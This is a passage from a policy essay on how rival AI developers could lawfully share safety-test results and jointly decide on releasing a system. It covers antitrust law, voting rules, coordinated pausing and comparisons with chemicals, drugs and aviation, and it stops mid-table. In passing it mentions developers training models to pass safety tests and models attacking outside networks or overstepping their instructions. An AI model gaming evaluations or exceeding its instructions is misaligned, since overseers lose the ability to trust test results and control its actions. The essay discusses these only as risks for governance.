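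*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese companies that copy American models. It claims that legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on testing and safeguards, but gives no example of a company abandoning a test for this reason. The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), says the bill's exemption would cover agreements made through the Frontier Model Forum. It lists Google as an endorser, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

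The senators had also filed the proposal as an amendment to the annual defence bill on 13 July, and the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", where amendments wait for possible consideration (Congressional Record, 2026). The amendment would protect exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, whereas the bill introduced ten days later would also protect the agreement to delay. If Congress used the amendment's wording, A, B and C could discuss a delay more safely than they could agree on one.

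The Senate has not voted on the amendment. On 14 July, a motion to begin debating the defence bill failed there, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60. Representative Bob Latta offered a parallel amendment in the House in June, according to the House Rules Committee (2026). The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. It is unclear whether that bill included Latta's text.

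In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, said the Schiff and Banks proposal was already part of the bill. The exemption could still be dropped in negotiations between the two chambers, which were unfinished in mid-November according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described lawmakers as seeking additions to the final text. The exemption is therefore not law, and its place in the defence bill is unconfirmed. The separate bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

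### Does Project Glasswing break the law?

Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

More than 40 large companies share technical data and best practices in private, and Singh fears that this could align their behaviour in the market at the expense of companies outside the group. She is also concerned that Google can use the model to secure its products and CrowdStrike has access too, while many outside companies that compete with parts of Google's business and smaller security firms do not. These excluded companies will be more exposed when similar models reach the public, including attackers. Singh thinks a court could view this exclusion as a concerted refusal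 to deal, in which competitors jointly shut others out, and that it could be illegal outright.

Singh also questions the reason for restricting access. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it thought the model might be too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it feared did not follow the release. Singh does not claim that Glasswing is a cartel. She recommends a business-review letter that would limit what the partners exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts and what they may use the model for.

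Anthropic does not appear to have answered her publicly, but there are good replies to part of her argument. A concerted refusal requires companies to act together, and Anthropic alone decides whom to admit. US law generally leaves a single supplier free to choose its customers. Her case would be much stronger if Google or another partner had asked Anthropic to keep a competitor out, but she offers no evidence of this. Anthropic also admitted more organisations in June, which weakens the charge of exclusion but does not remove it.

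Her point about information is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the partners' dealings with one another. Reports of a flaw in shared software resemble the exchanges the agencies approved of in 2014. "Best practices" is a vaguer category and could come to include product plans.

### Competition law in the European Union

If A, B and C sold the service in the EU, they would also have to comply with EU law, wherever they are based. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Restrictions by object are roughly comparable to the American per se category, because the authorities do not have to prove effects. Unlike US law, the treaty lets companies defend any restriction if the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share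 of the benefit, restricts competition no more than is indispensable, and leaves real competition in place. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission treats some exchanges of information as restrictions by object, including exchanges about future prices, intended commercial strategy and future product features that matter to consumers. The release plans of separate models could easily fall under the last two. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting could amount to a concerted practice, and that a company is presumed to use what it heard if it remains in the market. The Commission recommends using clean teams or independent trustees to handle sensitive data.

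In a 2021 case about diesel cars, the Commission distinguished technical cooperation from collusion. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total because they had agreed with Daimler, in technical meetings, not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. The companies had not fixed prices. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission also told the companies that other parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common filler neck design for the cleaning-fluid tank and joint work on dosing software. On the same reasoning, A, B and C could build a shared test for network attacks, but they could not agree to make their models no safer than the test required.

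## Who should decide, and under what voting rule?

A, B and C can probably agree lawfully on when to launch their own agent service, but they still need a rule for deciding. The lead developer could decide after consulting the others, two companies could outvote the third, each could hold a veto, or an independent body could decide for them. These rules require different evidence, spread the blame differently, and affect how much reason a company has to be honest about a bad result.

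### Four ways to decide

If A leads the project and has the final say, it needs to see the most evidence, because nobody else can correct its mistake. If B and C tell A only whether they favour release, A has to decide largely on the basis of its own test. B and C need less evidence, but their names are on the service, so they need enough to judge whether to stay in the project. A would take most of the blame for a bad release, which gives it a strong reason to ask questions. B or C would deserve some of the blame if it had withheld a finding.

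Under majority rule, every company needs to understand the others' findings, because two companies that have misread a warning can outvote the one that gave it. Majority rule also makes blame hardest to assign. If A and C outvote B and the service then harms someone, B's name is on a product it opposed. The contract could let B record its objection and leave before launch, but A and C may press B not to do so in writing, because the record could become evidence against them.

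Giving each company a veto seems to require the least sharing, since each can refuse based on its own tests. Because all of them must approve, they share the blame if the deployment causes harm. But a company that refuses takes the blame for the delay, and nobody sees the harm it may have prevented. Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board may have given each company a veto, but Microsoft's public account omits the voting rule.

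An independent body needs to see all the evaluation results, but the companies need only its decision. They may hope that the body will also take the blame. Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes that kind of protection. In a November passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that courts should apportion responsibility by fault. Under that approach, a company that hid a result from the body would still be held responsible for hiding it.

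The body would have its own biases. People would blame it for a disaster but rarely for keeping a safe product off the market, so it might be too cautious. If the companies paid it, it might be too lenient. According to *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying Accenture, the parent of its first embedded evaluator, $1 billion over five years. The body would also need the power to stop a release. thezvi's main worry about outside testing and audits is that they may have no "teeth".

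### Why a company might discount its own alarm

The usual argument for a veto is that one careful company can stop a mistake. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) challenges the same argument about juries, that requiring a unanimous vote to convict protects innocent defendants. It shows that unanimity can produce more wrongful convictions, as well as more wrongful acquittals, when many jurors vote strategically. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict, so a strategic juror considers what the evidence would look like in that case. If eleven others would convict, they have probably seen signs of guilt, and the twelfth may vote to convict despite private doubts.

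For A, B and C, releasing a flawed system corresponds to convicting an innocent person. In the earlier example, 10% of systems are flawed, and each company's test raises an alarm for 60% of flawed systems and 5% of safe ones. The companies vote in secret, without seeing one another's results, and one refusal stops the launch.

Suppose A's test raises an alarm. A's vote matters only if B and C both approve, and if they vote honestly, both their tests must have been clean. The risk of a flaw is then 19%, as in the pooling calculation. If a flawed release is 19 times as bad as a wrongful hold (keeping back a safe system), release is justified only if the risk is below 5%, so A should still refuse. Honest voting is therefore in everyone's interest, and the secret votes give the same decisions as pooling. The expected loss is 0.250 per launch, counting a wrongful hold as a loss of 1.

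Now suppose that a flawed release costs only three times as much as a wrongful hold. Release is better when

3p < 1 − p, so p < 1/4 = 25%

From its own alarm alone, A would put the risk at 57%, but two clean tests lower that to 19%, which is below the threshold. If A expects the others to vote honestly, it should approve despite its alarm.

With pooled results, the companies would release after one alarm. After two alarms and one clean test, the probability of a flaw is

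(0.10 × 0.60² × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.60² × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05² × 0.95) = 0.0144 / 0.0165 = 87%

so they would hold. A flawed system gets through if it sets off at most one alarm, and a safe one stays back if it sets off at least two:

- flawed and released: 0.10 × (0.40³ + 3 × 0.60 × 0.40²) = 0.0352
- safe and held: 0.90 × (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³) = 0.0065
- expected loss: 3 × 0.0352 + 0.0065 = 0.112

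If the companies vote secretly and honestly, any alarm stops the launch. They release a flawed system in 0.64% of cases and hold back a safe one in 12.8%, so the expected loss is 3 × 0.0064 + 0.1284 = 0.148. This is higher than the loss with pooling because a single alarm stops too many safe launches.

Strategic voting falls between these two. The companies cannot all ignore their alarms, because an approval from B or C would then tell A nothing and A should go back to refusing. In the stable outcome, each company approves despite an alarm with some probability s. B and C then each approve a flawed system with probability 0.40 + 0.60s and a safe one with probability 0.95 + 0.05s. After an alarm, A is indifferent between approving and refusing if the risk, given that B and C approve, is exactly 25%, which means odds of 1 to 3:

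(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.90 × 0.05) × [(0.40 + 0.60s) / (0.95 + 0.05s)]² = 1/3

The first fraction is 4/3, so the term in square brackets must be 1/2. This gives s = 0.075 / 0.575, or about 13%. Each company approves a flawed system with probability 0.478 and a safe one with probability 0.9565, so

- flawed and released: 0.10 × 0.478³ = 0.0109
- safe and held: 0.90 × (1 − 0.9565³) = 0.1124
- expected loss: 3 × 0.0109 + 0.1124 = 0.145

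Strategic voting is slightly better than honest voting by the companies' own measure because it releases more of the safe systems. But it also releases about 70% more flawed ones.

The share of flawed systems that get through rises from 11% with three strategic companies to 17% with six and 19% with twelve. Twelve honest companies would stop practically every flawed system, but they would also hold back nearly half of the safe ones. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the name "Jury Paradox" for the general result that, under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent person does not shrink to zero as the jury grows.

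### The best rule depends on the cost of a mistake

In this example, honest voting under a veto is stable as long as a flawed release costs more than about 4.2 times as much as a wrongful hold. The expected losses under each rule are:

| Decision rule | Flawed release costs 19 | Flawed release costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A decides on its own test | 0.805 | 0.165 |
| Majority, honest secret votes | 0.675 | 0.112 |
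| Veto, honest secret votes | 0.250 | 0.148 |
| Veto, strategic secret votes | 0.250 | 0.145 |
| Any rule, with all results pooled and the same view of the costs | 0.250 | 0.112 |

Majority rule matches pooling when a flawed release is moderately bad, because the best policy is then to stop only if there are at least two alarms. When a flawed release is very bad, majority rule is much worse than a veto, because a single alarm doesn't stop the release. Pooling does best in both columns because the companies can adjust their response to the evidence. It also works under any of the voting rules, since companies that agree on the evidence and on how bad each outcome would be will vote the same way.

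But pooling only helps the companies reach the decision they prefer. Suppose they treat a flawed release as three times as bad as a wrongful hold, when it is really 19 times as bad once harm to outsiders is included. If they pool their results, they will launch despite a single alarm and release a flawed system in 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.64% if they had voted honestly in secret with vetoes. Under the true weighting, the loss is 0.675 with pooling, 0.320 with strategic vetoes and 0.250 with honest ones. Sharing evidence can therefore leave the public worse off when companies undervalue the harm. A fixed release threshold, set with outside advice before any results come in, would reduce this danger.

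### Does it help to talk before voting?

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors don't speak to one another before they vote. Peter Coughlan's paper *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds a non-binding straw vote before the real one. If the jurors weigh the two kinds of mistake similarly, they can report their evidence honestly in the straw vote and then all vote for the verdict that the combined evidence supports. Nobody gains by lying, since everyone wants the same verdict once they know the same facts. A, B and C could do this by exchanging their results before they vote, even if each keeps its veto.

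Coughlan also considers hung juries, and finds that jurors have reason to vote honestly in a wider range of cases if a split vote leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal. The companies could similarly treat a refusal as a demand for further tests, not as the end of the project. A wrongful hold would then do less harm relative to a flawed release, so a company with an alarm would have less reason to ignore it.

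It is harder to get partners to report results honestly when they disagree about how much worse a flawed release is than a wrongful hold. Suppose C considers a flawed release as bad as 19 wrongful holds, while A and B consider it as bad as three. B's test raises an alarm, and the other two are clean. If B reports the alarm, everyone will put the risk at 19%, and C will veto the launch. B would rather launch at that level of risk, so it has a reason to hide the alarm. Under majority rule, B could report the alarm without blocking the launch, because A and B would outvote C.

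This fits a more general result by the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen, who showed in 2006 that under unanimity, people can be fully honest in discussion only if they all know that they share the same preferences. Under majority rule, full honesty is sometimes possible even when people are unsure what the others want. But majority rule creates a different temptation in the example. If A's test raises an alarm and C's is clean, C could falsely report an alarm too, to persuade the others to hold, which it would not need to do if it had a veto.

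The economists Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv found in 2007 that if people can talk freely before voting, every voting rule except unanimity makes the same outcomes possible. Members can settle on a decision in discussion and then all vote for it, so no single vote changes the result. Under unanimity, one person can always block the group. For A, B and C, how they exchange evidence would therefore matter more than whether they require two votes out of three or some other majority, but a veto would still matter.

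Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. But mistaken convictions were rarer under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

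These models suggest that a joint agreement should make honest reporting easy to check. A juror's evidence is private, so the other jurors cannot check it. Companies can show each other test records, which makes it difficult for C to invent an alarm. It is easier for B to omit an alarming result, unless all three companies have registered their tests in advance.

### A veto without evidence

Suppose that C has run no tests. With only the original 10% risk to go on, and a threshold of 5%, C would refuse every launch. But its vote matters only when A and B approve, and if they vote honestly, both their tests were clean. The risk is then

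(0.10 × 0.40²) / (0.10 × 0.40² + 0.90 × 0.95²) = 0.016 / 0.828 = 1.9%

so C should approve. It would do the same every time, and the launch would be exactly as safe as if A and B had decided without it. If A and B were voting strategically or had run the same flawed test, C would not know.

A company that supplies only data or customers to a joint project could easily be in this position. Its veto is still useful for one thing, which is refusing to sign until the others show it their evidence. It should ask for the results themselves, or for money to have someone else test the service. A company that has tested only part of the system is in a similar position for the rest, as A and C were when each knew about only one of the two conditions for serious harm.

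### Coordinated pausing

Companies can also base a decision on a test result instead of a vote. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023, when both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders working with them, test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and does the same for similar models.
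3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

Developers also pause publishing related research and restrict access to similar models already in use. Alaga and Schuett suggest that resuming might require meeting a higher threshold than the one that triggered the pause, such as passing more demanding tests.

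Under this scheme, an alarming test result from any developer pauses deployment of every developer's models. Because the pause is automatic, a developer cannot discount its own result when it votes. It can still avoid an alarming result by choosing easy tests or training its model to pass them.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the first, developers publish their results and pause voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, developers sign a contract to have outsiders test their models, notify one another of failures, and pause. They monitor one another's compliance, pay penalties for breaches, and take disputes to an independent arbitrator. In the third, all the developers hire the same auditor, who may warn the others when one model fails and who decides when work can resume. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing, and a regulator decides.

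In 2023, Alaga and Schuett called a single auditor the most promising version for now and legal requirements the eventual goal. The auditor would apply the same tests to every developer, so it could notice contradictions that two separate verdicts would not reveal. They thought only ARC Evals, since renamed METR, could do the job. METR now assesses OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but a single auditor would also need access to OpenAI's competitors and permission to warn each developer about the others' models.

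Proponents of coordinated pausing raise many objections to it themselves. No evidence yet shows that it works, so its supposed benefits are only plausible. A developer that signed a contract to pause could ignore it and pay the penalty. A leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to slow its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. Better algorithms developed during a pause could lead to a sudden jump in capability afterwards, and too many pauses over minor dangers could make people ignore a serious one. Outside auditors may also test a different version of a model from the one released, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4.

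Alaga and Schuett's answers vary in strength. Larger penalties, tied to revenue, might make paying to escape a pause unattractive. Keeping test questions secret would make it harder to train a model to pass. But they did not define when a model has failed or when two models are similar, and these definitions would determine how often everyone had to pause. They also thought the risk of Chinese developers catching up was overblown, partly because any pause would be short, but this was easier to argue in 2023 than it is now.

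In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Having developers scrutinise one another was among the least popular proposals, though respondents still favoured it, with an average score of 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was 1.2 among respondents from developers and 0.3 among academics, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey took place before OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

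A joint launch needs a much smaller agreement than a coordinated pause. A, B and C could agree that certain results, such as a model attacking an outside network without being asked to, automatically stop the launch of their joint service. The legal risk grows when one company's failed test also stops its competitors' separate products. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that a coordinated pause may be both the industry's most valuable safety measure and the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

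### Amodei's pacing proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes a broader, three-step form of cooperation. Developers would first admit embedded evaluators, then coordinate within democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, while governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wants developers to take enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators confirming this, but does not want training to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

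The second step is the most relevant to joint decisions. Holland & Knight suggests it could work through capability checkpoints. If a model showed a certain ability, such as breaking into software on its own at a given success rate, its developer would need specified certificates before developing or releasing it further. Each company would still make its own release decisions, but under a rule they had all accepted. Amodei also suggests limiting computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

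He wants governments to make such rules binding, but does not want developers to wait for them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while laws are being made, and that permanent embedded evaluators would make this work better. Evaluators could check whether a partner had kept its promise without giving its test results to the other developers. They would need to see the relevant training and releases, so the dispute over Apollo's access at OpenAI matters here too.

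The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that nobody can measure the rate at which AI improves itself. From the outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering questions. The article compares this with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. OpenAI has since offered one possible measure, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. It published figures on how its models' perplexity after initial training has improved, asked others to do the same, and proposed using the figures to pace development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so the figures may be a poor guide to how dangerously a model behaves.

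The objection is weaker for release decisions, because rivals can see a public launch on the day it happens. An agreement about when to sell a model is therefore easier to check than one about when to train it. Similarly, Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Yet a developer can use an unreleased model internally, including to build the next one, and rivals would not see that.

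Amodei also called in June for the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). This would give the government a veto over the companies' decisions. The White House Accord in September did not go that far. In *AI #188*, thezvi interprets it as permitting developers to meet and agree on safety standards, but the Accord does not change competition law.

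### Late results, disputes and withdrawal

A joint agreement also has to cover results that arrive after the deadline. Suppose that A's and C's tests are clean and B's is unfinished. The risk is 1.9%, below the 5% threshold, but it may still be worth waiting. If they release at once, the expected loss is 19 × 0.0193 = 0.367. If they wait for B, they will release only if its test is clean, and the expected loss is

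19 × 0.0193 × 0.40 + 0.9807 × 0.05 = 0.196

Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the loss from delay is less than about 0.17, or a sixth of the loss from never launching a safe system. The companies could set a final date for results in advance and treat any missing result as a refusal. Otherwise, B could avoid reporting bad news by finishing late.

When partners dispute a result, they first need to establish what they disagree about. If C says that A's alarm came from a broken test, they can hold the launch and repeat the test under a procedure they both accept. An arbitrator, like the expert panel in Alaga and Schuett's contract, could settle whether the test was sound. If the partners disagree only about how much risk to accept, further tests will not help, and they should apply the release threshold they fixed in advance. The agreement should also specify what happens if the arbitrator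 cannot decide in time, and holding the launch is the safer default.

New evidence after launch is harder to deal with. Suppose all three tests were clean and the companies launched at a risk of 0.8%. A month later, a fourth independent test of the same quality raises an alarm. The alarm is twelve times as likely from a flawed system as from a safe one, so the risk rises to about 9%. Before launch, that would have been enough to stop the release. But withdrawing a safe service may now cause a greater loss than holding it back would have, because customers depend on it. If the loss is twice as large, the threshold rises to 2/21, or 9.5%, and the companies would leave the service running.

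Voting rules can make this reluctance worse. If withdrawing the service requires everyone's approval, as launching it did, a single company can keep a dangerous service on the market. A, B and C could avoid this by allowing any company to suspend the service for a short, fixed period, during which all three see the new evidence. Resuming the service after that would require the same approval as the launch. They should also require that approval for major updates, since an updated model is no longer quite the one they tested.

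The companies also have unequal power to withdraw. A or B could stop the service by turning off its model, but if C withdrew its safeguards in protest, the other two could keep running the service without them, making it more dangerous. The contract therefore needs to require the service to stop whenever the safeguards stop. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, Alaga and Schuett say developers in their scheme should not publish the weights of their most advanced models.

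## How do other industries share safety data before acting together?

Chemical companies, drug companies and airlines all share safety data with competitors or partners. European chemicals law comes closest to what A, B and C need, because it requires companies to share test results and file them together before selling a substance. Drug companies that market a medicine together exchange reports of side effects. US airlines give their flight data to a trusted organisation that hides where each record came from.

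### Chemicals: one substance, one registration

REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, requires any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The company must submit information about the substance's properties, including its hazards. Companies that register the same substance must share their data and file jointly, as ECHA's *Guidance on data sharing* explains.

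A newcomer first asks ECHA whether anyone has already registered the substance. ECHA tells it which studies exist and how to reach the companies that submitted them. The newcomer must not start new tests on vertebrate animals until ECHA replies. If a suitable animal study exists, the newcomer must ask for it instead of repeating the test. It may also ask for studies that did not use animals. Both sides must then make "every effort" to agree on terms.

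The companies choose one of the group as lead registrant to submit the shared data for all of them. According to *The Registration Process*, from the Irish regulator HSA, the others then file their own dossiers with company-specific facts such as tonnage and uses. The lead registrant gets no special privileges, and each company remains liable for what the lead submits on its behalf. ECHA therefore advises companies not to pay just for permission to join the filing, but also to get at least the results they have paid for, or a summary detailed enough to judge the study independently.

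The owner of a study can usually keep the full report to itself. Other registrants need only permission to refer to it, and ECHA normally publishes the detailed summary. Similarly, A could give its partners a detailed account of its network tests without handing over every transcript. This works for chemicals partly because a toxicologist knows what a standard study involves. B and C would find it harder to judge an unfamiliar test from a summary.

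Companies share the actual cost of a study, and its owner is not allowed to profit. Suppose a study cost €120,000 and two companies have each paid €60,000. If a third company joins, it pays €40,000, and the first two each get €20,000 back. A company pays only for data it needs for its own registration. If the companies cannot agree on a formula, they split the cost equally. After 12 years, others can use the data for registration without paying.

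A company that does not want competitors to know it is interested in a substance can appoint a third-party representative, whose name the other registrants see instead of the company's. Companies can also use a trustee, similar to a clean team, to collect sensitive figures such as sales volumes and pass on only the total. Under REACH, registrants must not exchange information on production capacity, sales volumes or market shares.

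### Opting out, disputes and poor data

CNRS, the French national research centre, lists three grounds on which a company may file some or all of its data separately: disproportionate cost, protection of confidential business information, and disagreement with the lead registrant over which information to submit. The company must justify its choice and still belongs to the same registration. It must share its separate data with any other registrant that asks, even if it filed separately because it disagreed with the lead registrant.

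The same principle applies when companies disagree about how dangerous a substance is. In one ECHA example, a manufacturer classifies its substance as a health hazard because of a study. A second manufacturer does not, because it has never seen the study and has no adequate data. ECHA says the second manufacturer should consider asking for the study, and both should consider using the same classification. In another example, two sound studies reach different results because the manufacturers' production processes leave different impurities. The joint filing can then contain both classifications, with the reasons for the difference.

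If negotiations fail, the newcomer can take the dispute to ECHA, which may let the newcomer refer to the existing data without the owner's agreement. ECHA expects the companies to negotiate for at least a month first and advises them to keep careful records of their communications. When ECHA orders a new test after registration, the companies have 90 days to choose who will run it, or ECHA chooses for them.

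Many disputes are about money. ECHA cites its Board of Appeal's 2019 decision in *REACH & Colours* for the rule that newcomers should pay only for information they must submit. Getting companies to join was also difficult. HBW Insight (2016) reported the European Commission's view that companies had not used the sharing rules "to their full potential", and that this had especially harmed small and medium-sized firms. New rules in January 2016 required itemised costs and a way to reimburse earlier payers. ECHA also planned to make its registration software reject filings outside the joint submission.

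ECHA's compliance checks have often found that registrations lack required information, though these findings probably overstate how common the problem is because the agency tends to check files it suspects. They still show that companies can share data diligently and file weak evidence. If every registrant relies on the same poor study, joint filing spreads the study's errors to all of them. Similarly, A, B and C would learn nothing new by running one test three times.

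### Medicines: who must hear about a side effect, and when

Two drug companies often sell the same medicine, for example because one developed it and licensed it to the other. A doctor may report a side effect to either company, so the two sign a safety data exchange agreement, also called a pharmacovigilance agreement, to combine their reports. ProPharma's *Safety Data Exchange Agreements (SDEAs) and Pharmacovigilance Agreements (PVAs)* (2024) describes it as a written contract that sets out all the safety data and safety tasks of two or more parties. Partners may sign one during a medicine's development or after it goes on sale.

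EU guidance requires a company with a marketing authorisation, the official permission to sell a medicine, to have a pharmacovigilance (drug safety monitoring) agreement when it forms a partnership that affects its safety monitoring. According to Medicines for Europe's *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023), a clause or annex in the main commercial contract is enough.

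The most important data are individual case reports, each describing a patient, a suspected medicine, a reaction and the person who reported it. QbD Group's *Pharmacovigilance Agreements (PVA) simplified* lists other tasks the agreement should assign, including searching the medical literature, writing periodic safety reports, looking for new risks and answering regulators' questions. DDReg Pharma, a consultancy, adds that the agreement should name the company that keeps the worldwide safety database and specify what happens to the database if the partnership ends. It also recommends a standard electronic format for case reports and regular checks that both companies have the same cases.

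A small example shows why companies need to exchange every case, not just their conclusions. Suppose two companies each sell the same medicine to 50,000 patients. Each would expect five cases of liver injury from other causes, and each sees nine. Chance alone would produce nine or more cases about 7% of the time, so the result may not alarm either company. Together they have 18 cases where they would expect ten, and chance would produce that many or more only 1.4% of the time. The partners also have to remove duplicates, because patients who appear in both companies' records would be counted twice. Similarly, B's few unexplained runs may mean little until A and C check their own records for the same behaviour.

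EU law requires a drug company to report a serious suspected side effect to the authorities within 15 days and a non-serious one within 90. In clinical trials, it has seven days to report an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening. Partners therefore have to pass cases to each other before these deadlines. In the US, a company that appears on a medicine's label but does not hold the approval can either report a serious case to the regulator itself or pass it to the approval holder within five calendar days.

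The company that holds the authorisation answers to the regulator, even if it has given the work to someone else. If both partners hold authorisations, each answers for its own. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, applies the same approach when several companies share work on extra precautions, such as educational materials for doctors. Its *Responsibilities of MAHs participating in work-sharing initiatives for additional risk minimisation measures* (2017) says the contract should let each company obtain records held by a third party on demand and provide for audits of that third party. A similar clause would help A if it had to explain to a regulator why C's safeguards had failed.

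A signed contract doesn't guarantee that the exchange works. MHRA (2018) reported that its inspectors found written agreements that did not give companies enough control over outsourced safety work. DDReg Pharma warns against contracts that refer only to "applicable local regulations" without specifying what each partner must do. A promise by A, B and C to follow "industry best practice" would have the same weakness.

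### Aviation: flight data without names

TechCentral.ie reported that in September OpenAI's Chris Lehane compared safety cooperation among AI developers to aviation, where competitors have worked together for decades to raise safety standards. The best-known American example is the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched in 2007 with seven airlines. By September 2020 it had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said accounted for 99% of air carrier operations.

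According to ASIAS's *About* page, airlines voluntarily submit flight-recorder data and staff safety reports. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, removes identifying details and combines the data with other sources, such as air traffic surveillance, to reconstruct what happened on a flight. Airlines still own what they submit, and no member can directly see another's data. Each airline can compare its record with an anonymous industry average. ASIAS forbids members to use the information for punishment or for any purpose other than safety.

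According to ASIAS, its first study, on cockpit warnings that a plane was too close to the ground, led to three safety measures. In 2014, the industry adopted measures to address planes straying from their planned departure routes. These were the first measures based entirely on ASIAS data rather than prompted by an accident or incident. The programme also helped the FAA warn pilots about taking off with the wrong flap settings and, at San Francisco, about using performance data for the wrong runway. In 2022, its analysis led directly to a new landing approach at Denver that reduced the risk of collisions between planes using parallel runways.

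These results are specific and useful, but they are self-reported. The programme's effect on accidents is also hard to measure. The industry had already reported an 83% fall in its fatal accident rate by the time ASIAS began, so that improvement cannot be due to the programme. The work can also be slow, and the Denver change came at the end of a ten-year effort.

Confidentiality also limits who can act on the findings. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not give its own safety inspectors access to national trends that could have improved their oversight of airlines (DOT OIG, 2021). The FAA also lacked a robust way to prioritize requests for analysis. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (Guzzetti, 2013), an earlier audit, had already found that inspectors' access was limited.

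### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the agency that investigates US air accidents, included a lack of proactive data sharing and analysis among the safety problems. FAA data show that an airplane and a helicopter on two nearby routes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times between January 2018 and February 2025, including 348 times at 500 feet or less.

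Evidence of the danger therefore existed before the crash. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the FAA did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time, and did not adopt recommendations from local controllers and helicopter operators who had raised concerns. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026), a presentation by the head of the NTSB's safety data group, gives several reasons why others missed the danger. Helicopter operators did not know their flights had set off collision alarms in airplanes, the Army took little part in voluntary reporting, and the Army's own safety system showed no near misses in the area.

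There was also no standard definition of a close encounter. One FAA system counted 390 a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, while another counted about 66 a month within 1,000 feet. Early ASIAS estimates conflicted with later ones, and investigators had to set up a group to sort out the data. A, B and C would have a similar problem if they compared totals but each used its own definition of an agent "overstepping its instructions".

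The crash makes it harder to present aviation as a simple success story for AI to follow. Sharing data helped little when one important operator barely took part and the agency in charge did not act on the warnings. But the crash does not show that ASIAS failed, since much of the relevant data was in other systems and the FAA was responsible for the helicopter routes.

### How far each comparison holds for AI

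| | Does a regulator compel sharing? | Do participants use standard methods? | Do the data come before or after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (REACH) | Yes, between companies registering the same substance | Largely, through recognised laboratory tests | Before registration, though many older substances were already on sale |
| Medicines (safety data exchange agreements) | Yes, where a partnership affects safety monitoring | Case reports have a standard format; judging their cause takes expertise | Mostly after approval, with some exchange during trials |
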